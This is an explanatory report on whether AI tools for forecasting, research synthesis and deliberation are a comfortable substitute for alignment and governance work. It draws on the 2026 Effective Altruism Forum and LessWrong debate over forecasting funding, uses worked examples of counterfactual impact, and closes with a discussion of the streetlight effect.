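# Is building AI tools for better reasoning a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic AI risk?

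## What is the charge, and what work is it aimed at?

AI-for-reasoning tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true and decide well. This report considers three kinds. Forecasting tools put probabilities on future events, research-synthesis tools search and summarise the published literature on a question, and deliberation tools help a group find statements its members can accept. Proponents often call this work "AI for epistemics", using "epistemics" to mean the ways people form and check beliefs.

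Some of the people who build and fund AI tools for better reasoning do so because they fear that advanced AI could end in disaster. Critics reply that the tools are a comfortable substitute for reducing that risk. They say the work attracts these people because it is tractable, pleasant and easy to measure, and that other work would reduce the risk more.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Two fields address it directly. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It includes finding ways to supervise a system on tasks that its supervisors cannot easily check. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, agreements and company policies that constrain AI development, such as a statute on safety testing or a treaty on how fast states may develop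 AI. When critics say the toolmakers should be doing other work, they probably mean work in these two fields.

### The three kinds of tool

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. It usually consists of a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through lengthy research with prepared prompts and search tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, describes a trial of a system sold by FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had launched three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with a written rationale and 212 cited sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster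 (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave 5 to 10%.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't prove that they are accurate. Even the outcome in 2040 will be only weak evidence of whether a single forecast was right, since an event with a 7% chance may or may not happen. Forecasting contests therefore use batches of questions that resolve soon. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for people and AI systems, has about fifty questions.

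One research-synthesis tool, Elicit, supports systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the relevant studies on a question under rules fixed in advance. According to *Eliot* (2026), a paper on another tool for exploring scientific literature, Elicit helps refine the protocol, gather and screen papers, extract data and generate the report. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), the company's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes a version in development that plans which sources to search and how to group what it finds, then presents the results in a table. Clicking any entry shows the quotation behind it. He says most users bring questions from biomedicine or the drug industry, such as the burden of disease from antimicrobial resistance. OpenScholar, a research prototype, retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes a long answer with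 citations.

The best-known AI deliberation tool is probably the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants write down their opinions on a contested question. The system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, runs a simulated election with those rankings and returns the winner. This takes seconds, compared with minutes for a human mediator. In a large British study, according to *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted deliberation, participants rated its statements above those of human mediators. Pol.is, an older platform, gathers votes on short statements and groups the voters into clusters, which maps a disagreement without reducing it to one text. Both tools still depend on people who are willing to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and *Habermolt* identifies this demand on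 attention as the limit of such systems.

The category of AI tools for better reasoning has no sharp boundary. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "AI for epistemics" for any effort to get more truthful answers out of AI systems or to improve their users' thinking. That includes fact-checkers and much else. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists forecasting under "epistemic" applications but puts negotiation tools under a separate heading, coordination. Deliberation tools fit under coordination at least as well as under "epistemic".

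The border between reasoning tools and technical alignment is also unclear, which is a bigger problem for the charge. Stuhlmüller co-founded Ought before Elicit. Foresight Institute's short profile, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, describes Ought as a non-profit that explored ways of aligning AI, including process supervision, in which people check the steps of a system's reasoning rather than only grading its final answer. Elicit (2023) presented its own product as a demonstration of that method, one that would teach customers to demand transparency from AI companies. Whether a programmer at Elicit in 2023 was working on a reasoning tool or on alignment is partly a matter of labelling. A critic who says she worked on a reasoning tool instead of alignment has to draw a line between the two and defend it.

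### Why someone worried about AI would build them

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a project is meant to reach its goal. For these tools, the theory is that better forecasts, clearer evidence and easier agreement help governments and AI companies see dangers early and settle on a response. Better decisions at those moments would then lower the chance of a catastrophe.

The case for AI reasoning tools assumes that catastrophe would come largely through error. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want such an outcome and underestimate its likelihood. Funders have acted on this reasoning. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on such tools, which the foundation thought "could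 be decisive in averting existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

Reducing the risk this way takes more steps than the two sentences suggest. The tool must give a better answer than the decision-maker would otherwise have had. The decision-maker must consult it, believe it and decide differently as a result, and that decision must bear on the risk. If any step fails, the others don't help, and belief can easily fail. The blogger who tried FutureSearch also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's estimate of the chance was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and ruefully admitted to rejecting their advice the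 first time it hurt.

Proponents also appeal to differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt observe that a small push may be enough to reverse the order in which two abilities arrive. If reliable screening of synthetic DNA orders is in place a year before AI models can help an amateur design a new virus, the world ends up with the same two technologies as in the opposite order but avoids a year of exposure. For reasoning tools, the relevant contrast is between understanding and building. Forethought would like AI to become good at forecasting, policy analysis and strategy faster than at coding, robotics and biological research, though it presents this as a suspicion and admits some doubt.

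### Three claims in one

Calling work on AI tools for better reasoning a "comfortable substitute" makes three claims. The motive claim is that people choose this work because it is comfortable. The value claim is that the work lowers catastrophic risk less than the alternatives do. The displacement claim is that it takes people and money that would otherwise go to those alternatives. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as a short invented case shows.

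Ana is a software engineer with two job offers, one from a company that builds a forecasting system for government departments and one from a team that does alignment research. Suppose we could count in points how much a year's work lowers the chance of catastrophe, and that Ana would produce ten points in the alignment job and four in the forecasting job.

Ana should compare the counterfactual impact of the two jobs, even though the alignment job looks like the better choice. The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose the alignment team has a strong runner-up who would do nine points' worth of work if Ana declined, and would take a job with no bearing on AI risk if she accepted. The forecasting company has no other candidate, so its post would stay empty if she declined.

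| What Ana does | Points from the alignment post | Points from the forecasting post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the alignment job | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the forecasting job | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Takes neither | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Compared with the bottom row, Ana adds one point by joining the alignment team and four by joining the forecasting company, so she does more good in forecasting even though the alignment work is worth more.

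If the labour market were reversed, the alignment post would stay empty without her and the forecasting company would have a runner-up worth three points. The total would be three points if she took neither job, thirteen if she joined the alignment team (her ten plus the runner-up's three), and four if she joined the forecasting company. Her counterfactual impact would therefore be ten points in alignment and one in forecasting. The two versions differ only in who else is available to do the work.

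The same reasoning applies to the tools themselves. If a company would have built a useful tool six months later anyway, building it now only lets people use it six months earlier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this. They expect the market to supply valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and they think builders may be able to speed up the most lucrative ones by only weeks or months, but those with weak commercial incentives by many months or even years. Forethought advises builders to avoid anything that others have strong reasons to build better. In the Elicit post, Stuhlmüller invited his audience to ask whether all of this would happen by itself as AI improves, and said that he would not want to work on the dream if it was wrong.

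With both versions of the labour market in hand, each claim can be true of Ana while the other two are false.

Suppose Ana takes the forecasting job because she enjoys the regular scores and her colleagues' company, and she never compares its effects with those of alignment work. The motive claim is then true of her. The value claim is false, because she adds four points in forecasting and would add only one in alignment, where the team has a strong runner-up. The displacement claim is also false, because her only other plan was to work for a bank.

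In another version, she finds forecasting dull but takes the job out of duty. She wrongly believes that the alignment team has an equally good runner-up, and the post stays empty. Without the forecasting offer she would have taken the bank job, thinking that the alignment team did not need her. Here only the value claim holds. She made an honest mistake, and comfort did not influence her choice.

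Or she may prefer alignment research and be about to accept that job when the forecasting company calls. She works out, correctly this time, that the runner-up for the alignment job is nearly as good as she is and that nobody else will do the forecasting job, so she switches with some regret. The alignment team has lost an engineer to a reasoning tool, which fits the displacement claim, but the total has risen from ten points to thirteen.

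The full charge applies to Ana only if she picks forecasting because it is pleasant, the alignment post will stay empty without her, and she would otherwise have filled it. The total is then four points, when it could have been thirteen. If any of these conditions fails, "comfortable substitute" no longer describes her choice. Her work isn't a substitute if she would otherwise have worked at a bank, and if forecasting is the best thing she could do, she is lucky to enjoy it.

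The same distinction applies to money. A grant to a forecasting platform displaces alignment research if it comes out of a fixed budget for AI safety. A drug company's subscription to Elicit takes no money from alignment research, though the engineers it pays for might have worked elsewhere.

The claims also call for different evidence, and people can easily offer evidence for one as if it supported another. Job histories and funders' budgets are evidence about displacement. The value claim requires comparing two uncertain effects on an event that has never happened, which is hard for everyone, including those who favour alignment and governance. Motives are even harder to establish from outside, and people seldom know exactly why they took a job. A critic who points out that forecasting is fun has shown that someone could have a comfortable motive for working on it, but not that this motive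 decided their choice.

### How far the published criticism reaches

Critics have made the charge in print mainly against forecasting. Its fullest recent statement is the 2026 post *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The post criticizes forecasting platforms, forecasting research and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Most of the activity it describes is people making forecasts, so applying the charge even to AI forecasting systems extends it slightly, although the post does count grants for forecasting software as waste.

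Extending the argument from forecasting to research-synthesis and deliberation tools is a much bigger step, an inference that needs testing claim by claim. Some of what makes forecasting attractive has no close counterpart in the other two fields. Literature reviews have no public ranking, and they don't offer the pleasure of being right when others are wrong. Ratings can show whether people like a group statement that most members can accept, but not whether it is true or wise.

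The value claim may well apply to some synthesis tools. Even Forethought, which favours AI for epistemics, gives automating highly structured literature reviews as its example of a project that is not ambitious enough, because such a tool could work perfectly and still do little to speed up strategic thinking in general. But that judgement is about one narrow design, and it would not apply to a tool that helped officials weigh policies against one another.

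The displacement claim is the doubtful part of the charge when applied to deliberation tools. To extend it to Pol.is or the Habermas Machine, a critic would first have to show that the people who built or funded them would otherwise have worked on or funded alignment or governance.

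## Who has made the charge, and how have those criticised replied?

Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and has made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, where traders stake real money. He points out that he is arguing against his own interests, since his standing would rise if people came to see forecasting as useful. He kept the post in his drafts for three years. He had published it by 28 April 2026, when a rebuttal, *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, appeared on the discussion site LessWrong.

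Most of the people who answered him work in forecasting or fund it. They conceded much about how funders had spent the money, but pushed back more on whether forecasts have improved any important decision.

### A tool looking for a problem

Abramovitch complains that forecasters ask how to turn forecasting into better decisions, when he thinks they should start with a problem and pick whatever tool solves it. He compares them to blockchain enthusiasts, who believe in the technology and go looking for somewhere to use it.

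A commenter on LessWrong called the comparison unfair, because governments and political campaigns would plainly gain from better predictions even if few of them use any. The commenter added that seatbelts and childproof medicine caps worked long before most people adopted them, and that deliberate campaigns increased their use. Abramovitch replied that blockchain's promoters make the same argument about people without bank accounts, and that investors should stay away when a start-up's founder says the product only needs better marketing. He argued that useful things spread fast, as chatbots did. The commenter responded that vaccines, helmets and bans on indoor smoking were useful but spread slowly.

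Those examples do show that something useful can be adopted slowly. But seatbelt campaigners could cite crash statistics, which measured what they cared about. Forecasters' accuracy statistics don't show whether forecasts lead to better decisions.

Another commenter suspected a confusion of levels. On this view, a better decision is by definition one that rests on better-founded beliefs about what will happen. Someone who defers to well-calibrated forecasters (people whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time) therefore decides better, and asking for a record of improved decisions misses the point. The commenter offered this as the most charitable reading and had doubts about how effective altruists judge calibration. Even if the view is right, it covers only decision-makers who actually defer, on questions where the forecasters know more than they do. Abramovitch is asking whether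 many such people exist.

He also suggested an easier method, asking three smart people what they think. Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers predict the results of studies, replied that this is also forecasting, on a small scale, and that research has shown how to do it better. In her group's data, averaging several people's forecasts cuts the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and result) by about 60%, and a few further adjustments cut the remainder by about another 60%, a reduction of about 84% in total. Five forecasts are enough to get much of the gain from averaging. Another participant in the discussion doubted that public platforms would do as well, since Vivalt's forecasters know the methods and the setting, while a technical question on a general site may attract only a handful of guesses.

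Vivalt's best example does start from a problem. Before running an experiment, researchers must decide how many participants they need, which depends on how large an effect they expect. Forecasts supply that estimate, and she says she would no longer run an experiment without them. This answers Abramovitch's complaint about tools and problems, at least in Vivalt's field. It is a weaker answer for anyone who funds forecasting out of fear of an AI catastrophe, because making social science cheaper is a long way from preventing one.

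### How much money, and where did it go?

Abramovitch put the effective altruism movement's spending on forecasting at close to $100 million. He listed grants in the tens of millions to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict, and millions a year to Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. His list also included Manifold, Sage (which develops forecasting tools) and Squiggle (a programming language for estimates). He guessed that people in the movement had also spent thousands of person-years on forecasting, much of it in their spare time.

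Abramovitch got one item wrong when he wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts to help organisations with decisions, had received millions for research and teaching. Someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from client work. Abramovitch explained that he had added up totals from the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and promised to correct the post. In the LessWrong discussion he said that he might tally every grant and investment that weekend, and that he still thought the figure was about $100 million. The figure is therefore a well-informed person's estimate rather than a count.

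Another commenter estimated that perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future goes to forecasting, and only if one includes METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could develop within a few years. A further commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, granted $15.9 million in 2025 alone. If so, $10 million is too low for that year, but other donors would have to have given several million more to reach Abramovitch's "10s of millions per year". At the fund's 2025 rate, his total of $100 million is a little over six years of grants, so it is at least plausible. He later added that AI safety funds spend still more on forecasting under other names, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as forecasting.

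His argument depends on what the money was spent on as well as how much was spent. He reasons that if forecasting worked, funders would mostly pay teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions. Instead they paid for platforms and software, some of which would have found commercial funding anyway.

He met little opposition on this. The Swift Centre's representative thought forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had wrongly gone to platforms and research. The representative would keep a few hundred thousand dollars to maintain core platforms such as Metaculus. A forecaster who works for the centre said Metaculus had received a lot of money in five years without clearly changing much, and would have preferred grants to smaller and stranger projects. Both want more direct work with institutions, which the Swift Centre sells, so their agreement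 with him deserves more weight than their proposed remedy.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company that took part in some of the funded projects, defended the grantees by arguing that an $8 million grant is smaller than it looks. Much of the money was meant to change decisions inside the US government, which is expensive. Even getting a meeting with officials who control a budget requires an introduction from former senior officials, and procurement can then take months or prove impossible.

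Vivalt objected that Abramovitch had conflated prediction markets that make plenty of money without donors, people who trade for hours to prove that they are good forecasters, and infrastructure that serves a particular decision. Her examples of such infrastructure include forecasts that a funder buys to guide its grants, and forecasts for an official who would use them but has no authority to spend money on them. Basic research belongs with these, since it benefits people who did not pay for it. She would accept that donors should not fund profitable markets, but she found Abramovitch's title far too broad.

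The distinction is sound, but it defends less of the field than it first appears to. FRI, the biggest recipient by Abramovitch's count, runs research studies and expert panels, so it falls on the side Vivalt would protect. Whether its grants were worthwhile still depends on how much its research has improved anyone's decisions.

A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charitable organisation that has made many forecasting grants, offered another way of sorting such grants, into work on accuracy, on spreading the practice, on establishing it in influential institutions and on providing forecasts as a public good. The staff member, who has a strong forecasting record, would stop funding finer accuracy, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. On this view, the grants are valuable mainly for the habits they build in institutions, and the forecasts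 themselves matter little. Founders Pledge had recently paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Nearly everyone the staff member interviewed beforehand thought the benefit came from the process, which makes people write useful questions, air their disagreements, break an argument into parts and set a figure they can revise as events unfold.

This may be the most attractive defence of human forecasting, but it fits AI forecasting less well. When FutureSearch returns a probability and a rationale after five minutes, nobody in the ministry has written out a disagreement or broken down an argument. The staff member was talking about people, so applying the remarks to AI is an inference, and an AI system could perhaps prompt officials to do those things. But a funder who accepts the argument about habits shouldn't assume that it also applies to a tool that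 does the thinking for the user.

### Has any decision improved?

Abramovitch compares forecasting with causes that can show results. He cites hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI bills that have passed or nearly passed. For forecasting, he finds very little like "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions".

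Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote the longest reply. He co-founded the institute with Phil Tetlock, the psychologist whose work established superforecasting, and he declared his interest at the start. He said FRI had informed decisions on AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. It had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He could share few details because the work is confidential. Senior officials also took an interest in ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasters, after it suggested that AI might match the best human forecasters within about a year.

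Rosenberg's public examples are mostly citations. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from RAND, a policy research organisation, all draw on FRI's studies, as do *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. He also gives an example of FRI's work influencing a decision. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI asked forecasters about AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. They predicted that AI systems would soon score near the maximum on most existing benchmarks, and progress on those tests turned out to have little bearing on people's disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says that this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the tournament. Outsiders can see both the forecast and the decision, though the announcement alone does not establish how much the forecast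 influenced the decision.

Rosenberg thinks hens and malaria nets are the wrong comparison. He sees FRI as more like a think tank, or a provider of public data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to measure. He admits that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him. Abramovitch replied that such benefits can still be measured. He said Our World in Data can count its readers and citations, and FRI could estimate how much a decision was worth and how far it had shifted the odds of that decision. He added that diffuse benefits are no reason to fund FRI ahead of anything else with diffuse benefits.

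Another critic observed that Rosenberg's reply would be nearly empty without its AI examples, so FRI should compete for funding with the rest of AI safety, where the standard is higher. Rosenberg largely agreed. Most of FRI's funding has gone to AI questions or to automating forecasting, and he would classify its work as AI measurement, in the same portfolio as technical safety and governance. If a grantmaker accepts the comparison, FRI has to do more good with an additional grant than an alignment team would, and a list of citations cannot establish that.

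He also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI had yet to identify the people whose forecasts on AI deserve trust. He said it was still hard to tailor conditional forecasts (what would happen if a government adopted a given policy) to officials' needs. Forecasting's impact had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for, and he was uncertain whether it would be large enough in future. He promised a fuller account of FRI's impact and reposted his comment as a separate post in the meantime.

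A commenter under the repost objected to the example of scaling policies, saying that these policies are poor or that companies ignore them when profits are at stake. The commenter doubted that the policies would have been worse without FRI, and so did not count informing them as an achievement. The commenter also argued that FRI's advice may even have done harm, because superforecasters in the 2023 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at only about 1%, which the commenter called ludicrous. Rosenberg replied that the work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree.

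The objection is about counterfactual impact. A company's policy can be weak and still be stronger than the one it would have written alone, so weakness by itself doesn't show that the advice failed. Equally, the claim "we informed the policy" doesn't show what the company would have done otherwise or whether anyone there follows the policy. The complaint about the 1% has a different problem. Whether that advice would improve or damage a policy depends on how large the risk is, and people consult forecasters because they disagree about that.

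The weight a reader should give Rosenberg's statement about confidential influence depends on how likely he would be to make it if the influence were slight. For example, a reader might think there is a one in three chance that FRI has changed an important decision for the better. If a chief executive in his position would report confidential influence nine times in ten when it had, and six times in ten when officials had merely listened politely, the statement is 1.5 times as likely in the first case. It raises the reader's odds from 1:2 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. An independent reviewer who read the files might report a real improvement eight times in ten when there was one and two times in ten when there wasn't. That report would raise the same reader's odds from 1:2 to 2:1, or 67%. These figures are invented, but a reader who distrusts Rosenberg's optimism can substitute others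 and will usually find that his statement changes their estimate a little, and that the reviewer's report would change it much more.

Such a review seems feasible. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said the details might change his mind. Vivalt proposed that forecasters pool their unpublished projects and roughly estimate their effects, and offered to describe her own to an outside observer. Rosenberg agreed that asserting influence is not enough, and said FRI shares its case studies with its funders, who judge the value for themselves. Funders see more than forum readers can, but a funder who has already backed an institute has some reason to conclude that the money did good.

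A few people publicly described particular decisions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he used prediction markets on nuclear war to decide at what point staff would evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue, and how many emergency bags to keep there. Abramovitch called this interesting but did not change his view. Another commenter pointed out that prices in such markets understate the danger, because traders who bet on the end of the world have no use for the money if they win. If a quarter of nuclear attacks led to general collapse, as the commenter thought at least likely, a market price of 3% would correspond to a true chance of about 4%.

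Another reply cited research at Open Philanthropy on how hard it would be to grow meat cheaply from cells. The research plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as cage-free campaigns, by reducing enthusiasm for the idea. If so, forecasting deserves some credit for the help to hens that Abramovitch contrasts with it. A further reply mentioned an independent evaluation of the forecasts on cultured meat, and left room for doubt about whether they had moved opinion in the right direction.

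The founder of Cultivate Labs largely agreed with Abramovitch about the facts but disputed the explanation. Over twenty years, the founder's two companies had worked with more than 150 firms, government agencies and think tanks. Clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. Leaders ignored strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, late launches and budget overruns when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder now puts forecasts inside a wider account of a few plausible futures, which senior people find easier to use than a bare probability such as 63%, and has an obvious commercial interest in that approach. Still, someone who sells forecasts would not normally choose to report that good ones went unused. The report also matters for AI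 forecasting, because a more accurate system would not make managers more willing to admit mistakes.

### When should funders give up?

Some defenders call the early grants hits-based giving, in which a donor backs many long shots in the hope that one or two succeed hugely. Abramovitch accepts the idea but argues that anyone who gives this way must look for the hits and stop when none appear.

The Founders Pledge staff member said that not enough time had passed to tell. Rosenberg said that FRI was little more than three years old and that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had mostly begun in the last few years. Abramovitch asked him when it would be reasonable for the movement to give up. It is fair to ask any funder to answer that question in advance, because a funder could otherwise keep saying that it is too early to tell.

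On LessWrong, the commenter who had raised seatbelts argued that past results are irrelevant. Suppose $100 million of grants has produced $10 million of value, and another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The programme as a whole would still be a failure, but the new grant would return twice its cost, so a donor should make it. The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that the new grant returns two dollars on the dollar when the old ones returned ten cents. A donor needs some reason to expect a return twenty times higher, and the old record is the natural place to start the estimate.

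Defenders most often give AI as their reason. Rosenberg expects AI will soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, on any question, with explanations and with confidential documents as inputs. Vivalt added that if people won't use forecasts in their decisions, AI systems may use them in their own work. Abramovitch replied that almost every field can claim that AI will transform it, and that if AI systems are going to use forecasts, they will also make them, so donors can relax in the meantime. His second point applies to the AI tools as well as the older platforms, but it is weaker for anything that companies have little reason to supply, such as a set of questions on the risks of AI itself.

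One defender cited forecasters' careers as evidence of success. Joel Becker, another former leader on Manifold, went on to work on METR's studies of how AI affects people's productivity. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, helped write *AI 2027*. A lawyer wrote that they were able to work with Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, only because of a strong record on Metaculus. Sceptics answered that able people do well at many things, including forecasting, and that the lawyer's example was a forecasting job leading to more forecasting. The lawyer replied that most of the resulting report, on how fast robot production could grow, consisted of research and data. If forecasting does bring people into work on AI risk, the displacement claim becomes harder to sustain, but three careers can't show how often that happens.

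### The claim about comfort

Abramovitch comes closest to the motive claim in a section of his post headed "Feels Useful When It Isn't". He enjoys board games and bughouse, a team form of chess, and never pretends that he plays them to improve the world. He says forecasting is also a game, but a dangerous one because players can believe they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a market from 57% to 53%. He thinks this explains why the grants continue. In his view, forecasting has become part of the movement's culture, like living in group houses, whereas members give away a tenth of their income or avoid animal products for the sake of the effects.

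The forecaster from the Swift Centre partly agreed, and tries not to forecast without being paid because it can be a distraction. But the forecaster said that forecasting sharpens some people's thinking, and that there are worse things for a community to reward with status than accurate prediction. Another commenter said prediction markets had led people in two of the three offices where the commenter had worked to think more in terms of forecasts, and that this had affected which projects those people chose. The staff member from Founders Pledge accepted that forecasting has a higher standing among effective altruists than its promise or the evidence for it justifies.

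Another participant thought "distraction" was too mild a word. Trading for profit is zero-sum before fees, so the best forecasters' winnings come from other traders, some of whom may be developing a gambling habit.

The most telling remark about motive came from the founder of Cultivate Labs, who thinks grantmakers have favoured the easier problem. Work on accuracy, platforms and tournaments is "tractable, measurable, and produces clean deliverables", and the founder assumes this is partly why it keeps getting funded. The suspicion here falls on donors who like to see results rather than on people who enjoy forecasting. The founder is making an assumption about other people's reasons, but has spent two decades dealing with those people.

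Abramovitch also applied the claim about motives to Rosenberg. He wrote that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and that people who work in forecasting should expect to overrate it. This is a good reason to discount their testimony, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and it applies equally to alignment researchers who judge the value of alignment research. Abramovitch bases his wider theory about culture on his own experience and an analogy. He has no survey of forecasters or record of why any funder made a grant, so the theory is a reasonable guess that fits what several insiders say about themselves.

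### Earlier versions, and the turn to scenarios

Abramovitch compares forecasting with work on hens and malaria as well as AI policy, which led one commenter to say that he might really object to any spending on the long-term future. An objection from 2022 is more relevant to the choice between forecasting and AI safety work. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, had offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on when advanced AI would arrive and whether humanity would lose control of it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that such a prize would draw researchers away from looking for solutions, and wrote that someone could predict everything about advanced AI perfectly without making it any more likely to be aligned.

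The critic appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the share of time one part of a task takes limits how much speeding up that part can speed up the whole. For example, if forecasting makes up a tenth of the work of preventing a catastrophe, even instant forecasts would make the whole only about 11% faster. However, the law assumes that the other nine-tenths stay the same, and forecasts can change what people do with that time. One reply made this point about the Future Fund, saying that it might move almost all its money to AI if it learned that the danger was very high. Another respondent said that estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions.

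In reply, the critic put less weight on the original arguments and narrowed them to the claim that more forecasting is wasteful if a person's estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to change that. This is a useful test, and its result depends on the person. An alignment researcher who would stay in the field whether the risk were 5% or 50% gains little from a better estimate, but a minister who would regulate at one figure and not the other may gain a great deal if she believes it.

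Two years later, when Open Philanthropy expanded its grants for forecasting, Ozzie Gooen and Eli Lifland debated the matter at length on the Forum and then recorded a podcast about it. In his summary, Gooen attributes part of the disagreement to the lack of agreement on what counts as "forecasting". He writes that better "epistemic infrastructure" is important but that the best way to build it is uncertain, with options ranging from tournaments to much broader efforts. The debate did not settle how much money forecasting deserves.

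Lifland restated his position in a 2026 comment on the LessWrong copy of *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He agreed that forecasting in which a platform combines many people's quick answers to a precise question has a poor record so far. He thinks it may become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because the important questions will be easier to pin down and AI systems can do some of the work. But he is much more excited by work such as *AI 2027*, which takes deep thought and is valuable mainly for new ways of seeing the problem rather than for particular probabilities, and he changed what he works on for that reason. An organiser of annual surveys in which hundreds of people predict AI progress sounded similarly lukewarm. The surveys are meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and to find out who predicts well. The organiser spent 18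 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and the decision to run it was borderline.

Abramovitch had kept scenarios out of his post, but he told Lifland that his criticism extended to *AI 2027*. He thought its predictions were too aggressive and would make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland shared the worry but was unsure how serious it was. He thought many readers would still give the scenario some credit if AI made most of a leading company's staff redundant in 2030 instead of 2027.

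In a separate LessWrong discussion, another critic admired the team behind *AI 2027* but suspected that its members spent too much time on long written forecasts and too little on meeting policymakers, drafting recommendations and building a presence in Washington. Defenders replied that policymakers and the public ask for a concrete story. They described a scenario as one sample from a wide range of possible futures, with enough detail to make the danger understandable to someone who has never thought about it.

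## How does the streetlight effect work, and how has it shaped the choice of causes?

Critics of forecasting suspect that people work on it and donors fund it because the results are easy to see. That would be an example of the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look rather than where the thing is likely to be. Economists have described two ways it can arise among sensible, well-meaning people. Effective altruists have argued about it before, in a dispute over which charities deserve money.

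### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman helps a drunk look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. *Joke*, a discussion on a mailing list for linguists, traces the story in print to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. It also cites a French film of 1942 in which a man beside a street lamp tells a policeman that he is looking for his matchbox.

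In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences, the American philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the joke into a criticism of research. He had trained in logical positivism and had come to think that its philosophers spent their effort on tidy examples, such as "all crows are black", that had little to do with how scientists work. He thought an idealised logic of research was useful only if it helped explain how scientists actually reason. In his view, the drunkard's search had spoiled much of behavioural science and much of the work on its logic.

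The same book contains a second warning, which Kaplan called the law of the instrument. A child given a hammer decides that everything needs pounding. Abramovitch's comparison of forecasters with blockchain enthusiasts is a criticism of this kind. The streetlight effect is a different mistake, because the drunk has a sensible goal but looks in the wrong place. Someone who sincerely wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, and settles on forecasting because forecasts can be scored, is making the drunk's mistake.

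Looking under the lamp can still be right. Noam Chomsky used the joke to describe science in general, which in his view has no choice but to look where the light is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the park. If they are under the lamp, an hour's search there finds them nine times in ten. If they are in the dark park, an hour's search there finds them only one time in ten. The first hour then has an 18% chance of success under the lamp and an 8% chance in the park, so it makes sense to start under the lamp. If that search fails, the chance that the keys are there drops to about 2%, and the next hour is more than four times as likely to succeed in the park. The drunk in the joke knows that he lost his keys elsewhere, but nobody knows the best way to reduce AI risk. The fair test for people who work on reasoning tools is whether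 they would notice if that work stopped being the better bet.

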